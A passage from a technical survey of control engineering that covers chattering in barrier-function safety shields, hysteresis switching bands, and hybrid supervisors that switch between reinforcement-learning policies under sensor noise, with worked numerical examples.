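where *γ* is an increasing function with *γ*(0) = 0. The barrier function *b* may fall quickly far from the boundary, but only slowly near it. Hobbs and colleagues expected filters of this kind to avoid chattering. However, the proof assumes that the shield updates its command continuously, and a computer holds each command until the next step.

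Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, explain how this leads to chattering. In one of their simulations, a system with position *x* and velocity *v* receives an acceleration command *u*, and its safe set is defined by *b* = 1 − *x*² − 2*v*². The rate of change is

*b*′ = −2*xv* − 4*vu*.

When *v* is zero, *u* drops out of this formula, so the shield accepts any command.

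Suppose the system is at rest at *x* = −1, on the boundary of the safe set, and the task policy commands *u* = −1, which pushes it outward. The shield accepts the command because *b* is not changing at that instant. As soon as the system moves outward, however slowly, the condition requires *u* to be at least about 0.5. Once that command stops the outward motion, the shield accepts −1 again. The line *v* = 0 has become a sliding surface that the designer never specified. If the computer holds the first command for 0.05 seconds, *b* falls to −0.0075 and the system leaves the safe set.

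Such points are common. Brunke and colleagues show that they always exist if the safe set is bounded, a single smooth barrier function describes it and the command enters the dynamics through a constant matrix. They solve this by using two barrier functions whose derivatives stop depending on the command at different points. At 10,000 updates a second, the shield with one barrier function chattered and left the safe set, while the shield with two did neither.

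They also calculate how far the state can move between updates. If *F* is its highest speed and *L* limits how much the velocity can differ between nearby states, the distance is at most

(*F*/*L*)(*e*<sup>LT</sup> − 1).

For small *LT*, this is about *FT*. With *F* = 1 metre per second, *L* = 10 per second and *T* = 0.05 seconds, it is 6.5 centimetres, while *FT* is 5. A designer can shrink the safe set to allow for this movement. In the simulation at 10,000 updates a second, the two barrier functions needed margins of 0.0002 and 0.0007. At 100 updates a second, the required margins were so large that the shield could not always find an acceptable command. Without the margins, the shield still behaved well but had no guarantee.

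*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a shield can amplify a small command. In a simulation with 1,000 updates a second, the task policy always commanded −0.1, but the shield's output ranged from −3.20 to 2.04, and the system still left the safe set. On a small quadrotor, the task policy reduced the thrust by 5% of the aircraft's weight. The shield's correction varied rapidly between −14% and +37% of the weight, and the quadrotor also left its safe set. When the researchers moved the command toward a known safe fallback whenever the quadrotor was near the problem points, the correction varied only between −0.16% and 2%, and the quadrotor stayed in the safe set.

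Hsu and colleagues warn of a related problem with shields designed in discrete time from the start. A proof that every sampled state is safe does not cover the motion between samples, so the designer has to check that motion separately.

### What chattering does to a machine

The robot that switches 13 times a second would reverse direction 384,000 times in an eight-hour shift. Hobbs and colleagues mention wear, and *SMC in Power Converters and Drives A Review* (2021) lists high heat losses in electrical circuits among the usual effects of chattering. Rapid switching can also excite fast vibrations that the model leaves out, and these may damage actuators or make the whole system unstable.

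Levant's analysis suggests that much of the heat may arise in the actuators. He proves that in a mechanical system with infinitesimal chattering, the extra heat from the motion becomes negligible. His proof excludes heat inside the actuators, which have to follow every change of command.

Chattering can also make the model behind the safety proof less reliable. Engineers usually fit a model to recorded motion, which may include few rapid reversals. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that the model and its error bounds may then be inaccurate for the high-frequency commands of a chattering shield. If the real error exceeds the assumed bound, the guarantee no longer applies.

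Hard switching can interfere with the task even when it keeps the system safe. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* gives the example of a robot that has to lift a bag without spilling its contents. A shield with hard switching prevented the spill but also stopped the task policy from lifting the bag.

### Six shields under the same noise

*The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, September 2026) compared six barrier-function shields on safety and on the total variation of their commands. The simulated vehicle started 9.3 metres from a boundary and approached it at 6 metres per second. The command set the jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, up to 3.2 metres per second cubed in either direction. The task policy always commanded full jerk toward the boundary.

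The position readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the velocity readings had errors of 0.3 metres per second. Each shield updated its command 200 times a second for 6.5 seconds. Malik ran each shield 50 times and used the same noise sequences for all six.

| Shield | Safe runs | Average smallest margin (m) | Total variation of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| high-order barrier function | 64% | 0.01 | 2,186 |
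| exponential barrier function | 64% | 0.01 | 2,197 |
| high-order, with a 5 cm buffer | 100% | 0.06 | 2,178 |
| filter on the measurements | 0% | −176.14 | 0 |
| filter inside the constraint, real poles | 100% | 0.06 | 21 |
| filter inside the constraint, Bessel type | 92% | 0.03 | 47 |

A total variation of 2,178 amounts to about 340 full swings between the two jerk limits, or 52 a second. The 5-centimetre buffer made every run safe but hardly affected the chattering, which needed a separate remedy. Malik's design, in the last two rows, has the buffer and also smooths the part of the safety condition that depends on the noisy measurements, but not the direct effect of the command. With real poles, which avoid overshoot, the design reduced the total variation by 99%.

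The filter on the measurements had a total variation of zero because it never intervened. In Malik's implementation, the command disappears from the safety condition, so the solver returns the task policy's command. The vehicle ended up 176 metres past the boundary, as it would have with no shield. This result is little evidence for or against the common practice of smoothing the measurements and then using a model to work out the effect of the command.

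Malik's stronger general argument against such smoothing is that a filter always lags. If a simple filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds smooths the robot's distance readings, it shows 1.10 m when the approaching robot is 1.00 m from the wall. Smoothing reduces the noise but makes the supervisor act later.

Malik's design has a lag too, so his theorem guarantees only that the system stays in a slightly enlarged safe set. A faster filter reduces the enlargement but lets more noise through.

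The evidence for the large reduction in chattering is strong within this simulation, because the reduction far exceeds the variation between runs. The safety figures are less certain. The two versions of Malik's design differ by four unsafe runs out of 50, which could be chance, and even a design with 50 safe runs out of 50 could have a failure rate of several percent. Malik also names gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance as dangers of chattering, but the simulation has no gearbox or motor in which to measure them.

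## How wide must a hysteresis band be?

Moving the switching line farther from the wall makes the robot safer, but it still chatters because there is only one line. A hysteresis band uses two lines. For example, the fallback could take over when the robot is 1.0 m from the wall and keep control until it is 1.5 m away. The task policy then takes over again and brings the robot back to 1.0 m, and the cycle repeats.

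### Two thresholds and a memory

At 1.2 m, either policy may be in control, so the supervisor has to store which one it last selected. *Robust Hybrid Control Systems* (Sanfelice, 2007) describes hysteresis as this kind of memory and gives the example of a magnetic material, which becomes almost fully magnetized once the applied field reaches 1 unit and loses its magnetization only after the field drops below 0.1 units.

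In the hybrid model of the robot, the jump set now consists of the states with the task policy in control and *d* ≤ 1.0, and those with the fallback in control and *d* ≥ 1.5. Just after the fallback takes over at 1.0 m, the state is outside the jump set, so the robot has to move half a metre before the supervisor can switch again. With a single threshold, the state was still in the jump set after every switch, which caused the endless loop at two seconds. The two lines never meet, so the supervisor satisfies the condition from Johansson's notes that rules out Zeno behavior.

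The fallback crosses the band in 0.25 seconds at 2 metres per second. The task policy crosses it back toward the wall in 0.5 seconds at 1 metre per second. The supervisor therefore switches twice every 0.75 seconds, or about 2.7 times a second. With one threshold and readings every 0.01 seconds, it switched 67 times a second.

### Wider than twice the error

Suppose each distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 m. A reading of 1.0 m can then come from a true distance anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 m, and a reading of 1.5 m from one between 1.4 and 1.6 m. In the worst case, the fallback takes over at a true distance of 1.1 m and hands back control at 1.4 m, so it moves the robot only 0.3 m, which takes 0.15 seconds. The shortest possible task leg covers the same 0.3 m in 0.3 seconds.

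If *H* is the width of the band and *e* is the largest measurement error, the robot moves at least *H* − 2*e* between switches, so the band has to be wider than 2*e*. For example, if *e* is 0.1 m and the band is 0.2 m wide, a robot standing at 1.1 m can read 1.0 m and then 1.2 m, and the supervisor switches to the fallback and back without the robot moving.

To give each policy at least *τ* seconds, the width must be at least

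2*e* + *vτ*,

where *v* is the highest speed at which the robot can cross the band. This speed includes disturbances. A gust of 0.5 metres per second away from the wall raises it from 2 to 2.5 and cuts the shortest fallback leg from 0.15 to 0.12 seconds.

| Width of band (m) | Task leg (s) | Fallback leg (s) | Switches per second | Time under task policy | Shortest fallback leg with errors up to 0.1 m (s) |
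|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.7 | 2/3 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

The robot from the first section, whose readings were off by up to 30 cm and whose wheels took 0.05 seconds to respond, needs a band wider than 60 cm. A band of 1 metre would guarantee that the fallback stays in control for at least 0.2 seconds.

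Sensor error shortens the legs of the robot's path only when the error changes. A sensor that always reads 0.1 m too high shifts both thresholds by the same amount, so the legs keep their full length, but the robot comes within 0.9 m of the wall. The designer must therefore choose the band's width based on how much the error can vary and its position based on how large the error can be.

The same rule applies to errors that depend on the robot's position, such as errors in a learned safety margin. In the earlier example, a network's errors of up to 4 centimetres made its estimate cross zero at five distances. With a band wider than 8 centimetres, the fallback always carries the robot past all five crossings before it hands back control.

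Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so a band can only make premature switches rare. Suppose the band is six standard deviations wide and the robot is in the middle of it. A reading has to be off by at least three standard deviations in the wrong direction to cause a switch, which happens about once in 740 readings. At 20 readings a second, that is about once every 37 seconds.

### What a wider band leaves unchanged

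The task policy has control for two-thirds of the time whatever the width. It crosses the band in *H* seconds and the fallback crosses it in *H*/2, so *H* cancels from the ratio. The result is the same as the Filippov weight for sliding along a single line. The robot's average speed along the wall also stays at 2/3 of a metre per second. (If the velocities vary across the band, the share depends slightly on the width.)

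The robot also travels the same total distance as before, 4/3 metres every second, but in fewer, longer swings. The motors benefit because they change speed less often. With the half-metre band, the total variation of the command grows by 8 metres per second every second, compared with 40 for a single threshold and readings every 0.05 seconds.

A band does not resolve the conflict between the two policies. If the goal lies directly behind the wall, the robot swings between 1.0 and 1.5 m forever. Doubling the width halves the switching rate, but the robot is still stuck. In the earlier example with a staircase 10 m along the wall, the robot still reaches the stairs after 14 seconds.

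Hysteresis can end the switching when the policies do not conflict. Sanfelice describes a supervisor with a local controller, which performs well but works only near a target, and a global controller, which works everywhere but less efficiently. The supervisor picks the local controller near the target and returns to the global one only if the state moves well away. If the local controller prevents this, the supervisor switches only once. At the wall, by contrast, the task policy always brings the state back to the line where it loses control, so the switching continues.

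### Hysteresis in adaptive control

The theory of hysteresis switching grew out of adaptive control, where engineers do not know the exact behavior of the process they are controlling. They prepare several candidate controllers, each designed for a different model of the process. A supervisor compares each model's predictions with what the process does and scores the model by its total squared error. It keeps the current controller until another model's score is lower than the current model's by more than a fixed amount *h*, the hysteresis constant.

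In *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992) applied a switching algorithm that Middleton and colleagues had published in 1988 to several families of adaptive controllers. One result was a controller that can stabilize any single-input, single-output process that fits a linear, minimum-phase model (roughly, one whose inverse is stable). The designer needs to know only upper limits on the model's order and on its relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. The controller needs no extra test signals to learn how the process behaves.

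*Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995) states the central result, the Hysteresis Switching Lemma. The lemma applies when every score approaches a limit, which may be infinite, and at least one score stays bounded however the supervisor switches. The supervisor then stops switching after a finite time, and the score of its final choice stays bounded.

The reason is easiest to see when scores never fall. A controller has the lowest score when the supervisor picks it. By the time the supervisor drops it, its score is at least *h* above the new lowest score, which is no lower than the old one. A controller's score therefore rises by at least *h* between one time the supervisor picks it and the next. Suppose there are three controllers, all scores start at 0, one score never exceeds 10, and *h* is 2. The supervisor cannot pick a controller whose score is above 10, so it can pick each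 one at most six times, which allows at most 17 switches after the first pick.

This argument fails when there is noise, because noise keeps adding to every score. Morse suggests giving old errors less weight over time, but then the scores can fall and the switching may never stop.

*Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) addresses this with a relative band, which Hespanha introduced in 1998. The supervisor switches when the current controller's score reaches 1 + *h* times the lowest score. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor, even one that changes over time, does not affect this comparison. The supervisor can therefore use fading scores, which stay bounded, while the proof uses rescaled scores that only rise. *Scale Independent Hysteresis Switching and Some of Its Applications* (Morse, 1999)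 calls this scale independence key to proving that such algorithms work despite noise and disturbances.

Hespanha and colleagues prove that with bounded noise and disturbances and an otherwise exact model, the number of switches in any period of *t* seconds is at most

*N*₀ + *t*/*τ*<sub>avg</sub>, where *τ*<sub>avg</sub> = ln(1 + *h*)/(2*λm*).

Here *m* is the number of controllers, *λ* sets how fast old errors fade, and *N*₀ allows for a burst of quick switches. With two controllers and *λ* = 0.1 per second, the long-run average time between switches is at least 1.0 seconds for *h* = 0.5 and at least 1.7 seconds for *h* = 1. If this average is long enough, every signal in the system stays bounded. Without noise or disturbances, the switching stops and the output converges to its target.

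They also extend the method to processes whose unknown parameters can take a continuous range of values. The supervisor divides the range into *m* parts, finds the best-fitting model in each, and compares how well those *m* models fit. For these systems, they prove that the signals stay bounded despite modeling errors, if the errors are small enough for the range of starting states.

These results do not carry over directly to a safety shield. In adaptive control, at least one candidate controller can complete the task if the supervisor leaves it in charge. At the wall, the task policy alone would hit the wall and the fallback alone would make no progress, so nothing makes the switching stop.

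A relative band also fails at the edge of a safe set, where the safety margin is zero, because a percentage of zero is zero. Hespanha and colleagues therefore require scores to stay above some positive number. A supervisor that takes over when the margin is zero needs a band of fixed width instead.

Morse remarks that computation time reduces the need for hysteresis, whose original purpose was to prevent unbounded chattering. This applies more to the mathematics than to machines, because a bounded switching rate can still wear out motors, as it does in the robot that switches 67 times a second.

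### Adding thresholds on the rate

In *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, Wintz and Sanfelice design a supervisor for a safety shield that checks two quantities. The first is a barrier function *b* (which they define with the opposite sign). The second is *b*′<sub>task</sub>, the rate at which *b* would change at the current state if the task policy were in control. The supervisor can calculate this rate from a model of the machine even while the fallback has control.

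Each quantity has two thresholds, with 0 ≤ *b*<sub>low</sub> < *b*<sub>high</sub> and 0 ≤ *r*<sub>low</sub> < *r*<sub>high</sub>. The switching rules are:

- The fallback takes over when *b* ≤ *b*<sub>low</sub> and *b*′<sub>task</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>low</sub>. The state is close to the boundary, and the task policy is not moving it away fast enough.
- The task policy regains control when *b* ≥ *b*<sub>high</sub> or *b*′<sub>task</sub> ≥ *r*<sub>high</sub>. Either the state is far from the boundary, or the task policy would move it away quickly.

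For the robot, let *b* = *d* − 1, with thresholds of 0 and 0.5. The task policy always approaches the wall at 1 m/s, so only the distance matters. Now suppose *r*<sub>high</sub> is 0.3 m/s and the task policy finds a new route that leads away from the wall at 0.5 m/s. The supervisor hands back control at once, even at 1.1 m, whereas a band on distance alone would keep the fallback in control until 1.5 m.

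Wintz and Sanfelice prove that the state stays in the safe set for as long as the execution lasts. They assume that the velocity under each policy is a continuous function of the state, and that *b* does not fall under the fallback in a thin layer just outside the set. To leave the set, the state would have to pass through that layer with *b* falling. The second assumption rules this out when the fallback is in control. When the task policy is in control, *b* cannot fall there either. It is already below *b*<sub>low</sub>, so the supervisor would have switched to the fallback unless *b*′<sub>task</sub> was at least *r*<sub>low</sub>, which is never negative.

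Full forward invariance also requires that the thresholds vary continuously with the state and that the state not escape to infinity in finite time. Every bounded execution then lasts for an infinite number of seconds.

In one simulation, a cart had to avoid a disk of radius 1 around position 5 and speed 0, so it could pass position 5 only at a speed of at least 1. The task policy alone would have entered the disk. The thresholds were 0.1 and 1 for both *b* and its rate. The supervisor first switched based on the value of *b*, and at 2.4 seconds it returned control to the task policy early because that policy would have moved the state away fast enough.

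In another simulation, the task policy was a model predictive controller, which repeatedly computes the best commands for a short period ahead. The cart just touched the edge of the disk when the computations finished instantly, but entered it when they had small random delays. With the supervisor, the cart stayed out despite the delays. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a command computed earlier and then held is not a continuous function of the current state. Wintz and Sanfelice say they would like to relax the continuity assumption, and they also leave disturbances to future work.

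### A guaranteed time between switches

Under these conditions, every bounded execution has some minimum time between switches. But the minimum can differ from one execution to another, and it could be shorter than one tick of the processor's clock. Wintz and Sanfelice therefore add a condition that gives one minimum time *τ* for all executions. Take any state *z*₀ where the fallback hands back control and any state *z*₁ where it takes over. The distance between them must satisfy

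|*z*₀ − *z*₁| ≥ *τ* |*f*<sub>fallback</sub>(*z*₀)| *e*<sup>*L*<sub>fallback</sub>*τ*</sup> and |*z*₀ − *z*₁| ≥ *τ* |*f*<sub>task</sub>(*z*₁)| *e*<sup>*L*<sub>task</sub>*τ*</sup>.

The left side is the gap between the two switching regions. The right side is an upper limit on how far the system can move in *τ* seconds, based on its speed at the end of the leg. The exponential accounts for changes in speed during that time. The Lipschitz constant *L* has the same meaning as in Brunke and colleagues' bound on the movement between updates.

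At the wall the velocities are constant, so both Lipschitz constants are zero. The gap is 0.5 metres and the fallback's speed is 2 metres per second, so *τ* = 0.25 seconds, which equals the duration of the fallback leg. For the task policy the limit is 0.35 seconds, but its leg lasts 0.5 seconds. The limit is shorter because the condition uses the robot's full speed of √2 metres per second, including motion along the wall that does not bring it closer to the other threshold.

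The bound can be very small when the task policy is a neural network. Suppose the velocity under that policy could change by up to 100 metres per second for each metre of movement. With the same gap and speed at the line, the guaranteed time drops to about 0.026 seconds. Actual legs may be much longer, but the theorem cannot rule out a sudden burst of speed.

The thresholds can depend on the state, which helps when a system moves faster in some places than in others. In an example by Wintz and Sanfelice, the safety margin shrinks at speed *p* under the task policy and grows at speed *p* under the fallback. The printed equations make *p* grow exponentially, but the plotted run, which covers 35 seconds and values of *p* up to about 40, suggests that *p* rises by 1 each second. A band of width 1 would take about 0.1 seconds to cross at *p* = 10 and 0.03 seconds at *p* = 35. Their fallback instead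 takes over at a margin of 1 + *p* and hands back control at 2 + 2*p*, so the band widens as the speed increases. The theorem guarantees at least 0.25 seconds between switches. From *p* = 10, the fallback runs for 1.3 seconds and the task policy for about 1.0.

They also construct a counterexample in which the band narrows. The thresholds are 0 and *e*<sup>−*p*²</sup>, the state moves between them at speed 1, and *p* grows exponentially. If *p* starts at 1, the gap shrinks from 0.37 to 0.0006 after one second and 0.000000002 after a second and a half. The supervisor satisfies every condition of the invariance theorem and its thresholds never meet, yet the switching accelerates without limit. The switches do not accumulate at any finite time, so the execution is not Zeno, but they eventually come too fast for any processor to execute.

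The proofs assume that the supervisor checks its conditions continuously. Wintz and Sanfelice warn that periodic checks do not guarantee that the state stays in the safe set. For example, a state that starts on the boundary with the task policy in control can leave before the first check. They suggest keeping the region where the task policy regains control farther from the boundary than the state can travel between checks.

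This is not enough for the robot at the wall. Its release threshold is half a metre inside the safe set, much farther than it can travel in 0.05 seconds. But as it approaches the wall, it can still overshoot the line by up to 5 centimetres between readings, just as it did with a single threshold. The margin is needed at the threshold where the fallback takes over. The rate rule also needs care, because a robot moving away from the wall at one reading can turn back before the next.

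### Where to put the band

A band centered on the 1 m safety limit, with thresholds at 0.75 and 1.25 m, would keep the robot's average distance at 1 m but take it past the limit in every cycle. The whole band should therefore lie inside the safe set, as it does in Wintz and Sanfelice's design.

The lower threshold also has to allow for the imperfections from the previous section, which together can make the robot overshoot it by up to 0.255 m. Raising the upper threshold does not reduce this overshoot. To keep the robot at least 1 m from the wall, the fallback has to take over at 1.255 m, which puts the upper threshold of a 0.5 m band at 1.755 m. For a robot with inertia, the thresholds should apply to a barrier function that includes speed.

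A hysteresis band can also apply to the command's effect on the barrier function, rather than to the safety margin. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (Verginis, Djeumou and Topcu, 2021) presents a safety controller that estimates a machine's unknown dynamics from data as it runs. At some states the command has almost no effect on the barrier function, which is also what made Brunke and colleagues' shield chatter. When the estimated effect falls below a lower threshold, the controller switches to another barrier function on which the command has more effect. It switches back only after the effect on the first function has risen above a higher threshold. Each new barrier function marks a smaller set inside the previous one, so these switches do not enlarge the region the machine may enter.

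### What the band costs the task

Wintz and Sanfelice use simulations to test whether the constraint holds, but they do not measure how much the band slows the task. For the robot at the wall, the band's effect depends on the job. The half-metre band leaves average speed along the wall unchanged but raises the average distance from the wall from 1.0 to 1.25 m. If the robot is inspecting the wall with a camera that works only within 1.2 m, it gets a usable view 40% of the time with this band and all the time with a 0.2-metre band.

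If the task policy reaches the line only occasionally, a wider band also makes the robot lose more progress. For example, the robot might normally drive parallel to the wall at 1.2 m, with an occasional gust pushing it to 1.0 m. Each time, the fallback keeps control for *H*/2 seconds and the robot loses *H*/2 metres of progress, which is 25 cm for the half-metre band and 50 cm for a band twice as wide. When the task policy always heads straight back to the line, the total loss does not depend on the width, because doubling the width halves the number of interventions.

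If each switch takes time, a narrower band makes the robot slower. If the robot stands still for 0.05 seconds at every switch, its average speed along the wall is *H*/(1.5*H* + 0.1). This gives 0.40 metres per second for a 0.1-metre band, 0.59 for half a metre and 0.63 for a full metre. Most of the benefit comes from the first half-metre, so there is little reason to make the band wider than sensor errors and motor response require.

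The robot must also be able to reach the upper threshold. In a passage where it can get no farther than 1.3 m from the wall, a release threshold of 1.5 m leaves the fallback in control permanently, even though no one intended it to latch. The rate rule does not help when the task policy would drive parallel to the wall, because the rate is then zero and *r*<sub>high</sub> must be positive.

The designer can lower the release threshold inside the passage, but sensor errors limit how much this helps. If readings can be 0.1 m too low, the threshold must be 1.2 m or less to guarantee that the robot reaches it. The band is then at most 0.2 m wide, which is only twice the largest error, so the fallback is not guaranteed any time in control. If errors are at most 0.05 m, the release threshold can be 1.25 m, and the fallback keeps control for at least 0.075 seconds.

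## Do hysteresis and timers protect learned policies from sensor noise?

The robot's designer chose the line at 1 metre and so knew where to put the hysteresis band. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and it may end up with switching lines that nobody chose. Suppose such a policy drives a vehicle toward a goal behind an obstacle. It steers left when the vehicle is left of the center line and right when the vehicle is right of it. Both routes are equally good on the line itself, and a one-centimetre shift across it reverses the best action.

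### Critical points

De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, call such states critical points. From different starting states close to a critical point, the system can move in opposite directions and never cross back.

At the wall, the two policies push the robot toward the switching line, but at a critical point they push the system away from it, so the surface is repelling. Without noise, a vehicle near the line soon leaves it, but noise can hold the vehicle there. If the vehicle is 2 centimetres left of the line and the sensor places it 5 centimetres too far right, it steers right and crosses the line. If the next error has the opposite sign, the vehicle steers left and crosses back. While the vehicle is closer to the line than the size of the error, the sign of the error determines which way it steers.

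Even very small sensor errors can cause chattering, although the vehicle then has to start very close to the switching line. Control theorists knew about this problem long before anyone studied it in trained policies. *Stability and stabilization*, a 1999 theory paper, describes errors that make a controller chatter around the top of a circle, and proposes waiting a minimum time before measuring again.

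### Stuck on a circle, and into an obstacle

De Priester and colleagues demonstrated the problem in policies trained with two common methods. The first was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps. The policy had to move a point around a circle of radius 1, at up to 1 radian per second, to the rightmost position. After training, it moved the point clockwise from the upper half and counterclockwise from the lower half, which made the leftmost position a critical point.

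The policy ran for 4 seconds with noise of magnitude 0.1 added to the measured position. At full speed, the moving point can travel half the circle in 3.1 seconds. Runs that started well above or below the critical point reached the target, but a run that started at the critical point was still near it after 4 seconds.

The second method was the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each available action and picks the best. A vehicle always moved forward at speed 1, and the policy chose its sideways speed from five values between −1 and 1. The goal was 3 units ahead, behind an obstacle. With noise of 0.1 in the sideways position, the vehicle got past the obstacle when it started 0.15 to either side of the center line, but when it started on the line, it kept moving forward while the policy switched back and forth, and it crashed. The point on the circle had only failed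 to reach its target.

### Two policies with an overlap

Their remedy, which they call HyRL, replaces the single policy with two policies and a supervisor that remembers which one is in use. It has seven steps, shown here for the circle:

1. Train one policy on all states.
2. Find its critical points, in this case the leftmost position, at an angle of π.
3. Split the states into two regions that meet at the critical points. These are the upper and lower halves of the circle.
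4. Treat the trained policy as two policies, one for each region.
5. Extend each region past the critical points by running the motion backward in time for half a second and adding the states it reaches. The upper region now covers angles from 0 to 1.13π, and the lower region covers 0.87π to 2π.
6. Retrain each policy on its extended region, starting from the original policy.
7. Keep the current policy in control until the state leaves its region, then switch to the other.

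The two regions now overlap by 0.26π, or about 0.8 radians, and this overlap acts as a hysteresis band. A point at the leftmost position keeps going in whichever direction it started, and it has to travel about 0.4 radians the wrong way before the supervisor changes policy.

Retraining also makes learning easier, because each new policy has to learn only one direction. A neural network has difficulty representing a sudden reversal, since its output usually varies continuously. De Priester and colleagues argue that this second round of training is no more demanding than the first.

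The tests ran HyRL from five starting positions in each problem, with each of its two policies initially in control. PPO again got stuck at the critical point, and DQN again hit the obstacle. HyRL reached the target in every plotted run under the same noise.

They require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. This is too weak if errors can go either way, because the overlap then has to be wider than twice the largest error, as in the previous section. With errors of up to 0.1, it has to be wider than 0.2. The circle's overlap easily meets this requirement, but the vehicle's may not, because the plotted runs show only that it is at least 0.11.

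### Many obstacles and a hostile sensor

*MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a vehicle that steers past many obstacles. The vehicle controls its forward speed and rate of turn using its distance and direction to the goal and a small overhead image of its surroundings. The obstacles are far enough apart that only one is visible at a time.

The critical points are harder to find here than on the circle. A search program starts pairs of simulations on opposite sides of each candidate state and checks whether the paths diverge. It groups the candidates whose paths diverge and repeats the test with pairs that start closer together. The researchers then train one policy to pass an obstacle clockwise and another to pass it counterclockwise. Leaving the assigned region reduces a policy's reward as much as a collision does.

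They do all of this for a single obstacle and transfer the regions to the others with a change of coordinates. The supervisor therefore stores both the passing direction and the current obstacle. The areas assigned to neighboring obstacles also overlap. Without this overlap, the supervisor could chatter between two obstacles, or even show Zeno behavior, at the border between their areas.

The tests used courses with eight and ten obstacles and four kinds of noise:

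| Position error (each coordinate) | Heading error (radians) | Ordinary PPO policy | MultiHyRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stuck from a few starts | reached the goal |
| 0.2 | 0 | stuck from many starts | reached the goal |
| 0 | 0.3 | stuck from many starts | reached the goal |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | stuck from many starts | reached the goal |

A few runs in the first row got stuck even without measurement error, because of the same topological obstruction that made smooth controllers fail in the section on sliding. MultiHyRL avoids this obstruction, but without noise it usually took a slightly longer path than the ordinary policy.

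In further simulations, the obstacles moved more slowly than the vehicle and the position error was 0.2. The ordinary policy hit some obstacles, while MultiHyRL hit none. The two also played a simplified game of Capture the Flag, and MultiHyRL led 6 to 1 in the last frame shown.

De Priester and colleagues describe the noise as an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to mislead the policy. In the main tests it was a fixed pattern whose sign flipped at every reading, 20 times a second. This is a severe test for a policy without memory, because each flip can reverse the steering. A better attack on a supervisor with memory would keep the error at one sign until the supervisor switched, then reverse it. A wide enough overlap should withstand this attack too, but De Priester and colleagues did not test it. They also did not test blurred or distorted images.

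### Choosing by value

Both methods need to know where the critical points are. De Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, remove this requirement by using value functions. A policy's value at a state is the expected total reward from following it from there, with later rewards counting for less. The simplest supervisor always selects the policy with the highest value.

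The first example is a point *z* on a line with targets at −1 and 1. Policy 1 gives *z*′ = −1 − *z* and policy 2 gives *z*′ = 1 − *z*, so each moves the point toward its target at a speed equal to the remaining distance. The reward is higher the closer the point is to either target. Between the targets, the supervisor selects the policy for the nearer one, which makes *z* = 0 a critical point. When *z* is more than about 1.6 from 0, the supervisor selects the policy for the farther target, because both policies move the point in the same direction there and that one moves it faster.

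The supervisor chooses every 0.05 seconds. De Priester and Sanfelice added an error of 0.3 that changed sign at each choice, and runs that started near zero never reached a target. With this alternating error, the point ends up swinging about 0.025 to either side of zero.

Random errors are much less effective at keeping the point near zero. If each error is independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.3 and 0.3, the supervisor picks the right policy slightly more often than the wrong one. On average, the point then moves away from zero at 2.3 times its distance per second, so the distance doubles about every 0.3 seconds. Independent random errors slow the point's movement away from zero, but only errors with some pattern can keep it nearby indefinitely.

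De Priester and Sanfelice also define critical points through the value functions. At a critical point, two policies tie for the highest value, and following either one raises its own value and lowers the other's. The tie then breaks in favor of whichever policy is in control, unless noise interferes.

### A timer that looks ahead

Their supervisor adds a timer to the value comparison. It changes policy only if the timer has run out and another policy has a higher value than the current one. After each change it resets the timer and calculates a new waiting time.

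For this calculation it uses a model of the system to predict the next stretch of motion under the new policy. It looks for the earliest moment at which some other policy would be better by a relative margin *μ*:

(*V*<sub>other</sub> − *V*<sub>current</sub>) / (|*V*<sub>current</sub>| + *ϵ*) ≥ *μ*,

where *ϵ* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With *μ* = 0.1, a rival with a predicted value of −0.44 beats a current policy at −0.50, because the difference of 0.06 is 12% of 0.50. The waiting time runs until that moment. If the model predicts no such moment, the supervisor waits for a fixed maximum time.

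The first formal result is that the supervisor is never Zeno if the value functions are continuous and the policies and dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which limits how sharply they can change from one state to the next. Immediately after a switch, the new policy has the highest value, so the condition for another switch does not hold. Every run then continues forever, and every bounded run has some minimum time between switches.

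The main theorem states that the system approaches the targets from every starting state and that bounded noise cannot make it chatter. It has two further assumptions. Each policy must be able to bring the system to its own target from anywhere. Each value function must also be highest at that policy's target and fall steadily with distance from it. The proof measures how far the current policy's value is below its maximum. This shortfall shrinks as the policy approaches its target, and it shrinks again when the supervisor changes to a policy with a higher value. (The last step also needs the policies to have equal maximum values, as they do on the line.)

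The second assumption fails in the line example. The reward depends on the distance to the nearest target, so policy 1 has a higher value at *z* = 1, where it starts on the other target, than at *z* = 0. With the stated reward and discount, the two values are about −0.23 and −0.32 times the weight on distance. The supervisor prefers the farther target beyond 1.6 for the same reason. If each value fell steadily with distance, the policy for the nearer target would always have the higher value in this symmetrical problem. The plotted runs reach the targets, but the theorem as stated does not explain why.

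The part of the proof about noise shows that the waiting time is always greater than zero, so the supervisor cannot switch arbitrarily fast. This is weaker than the word "robust" may suggest, because the supervisor could still alternate slowly between controllers, and the proof does not show that the system gets away from the critical point.

### How long must the timer be?

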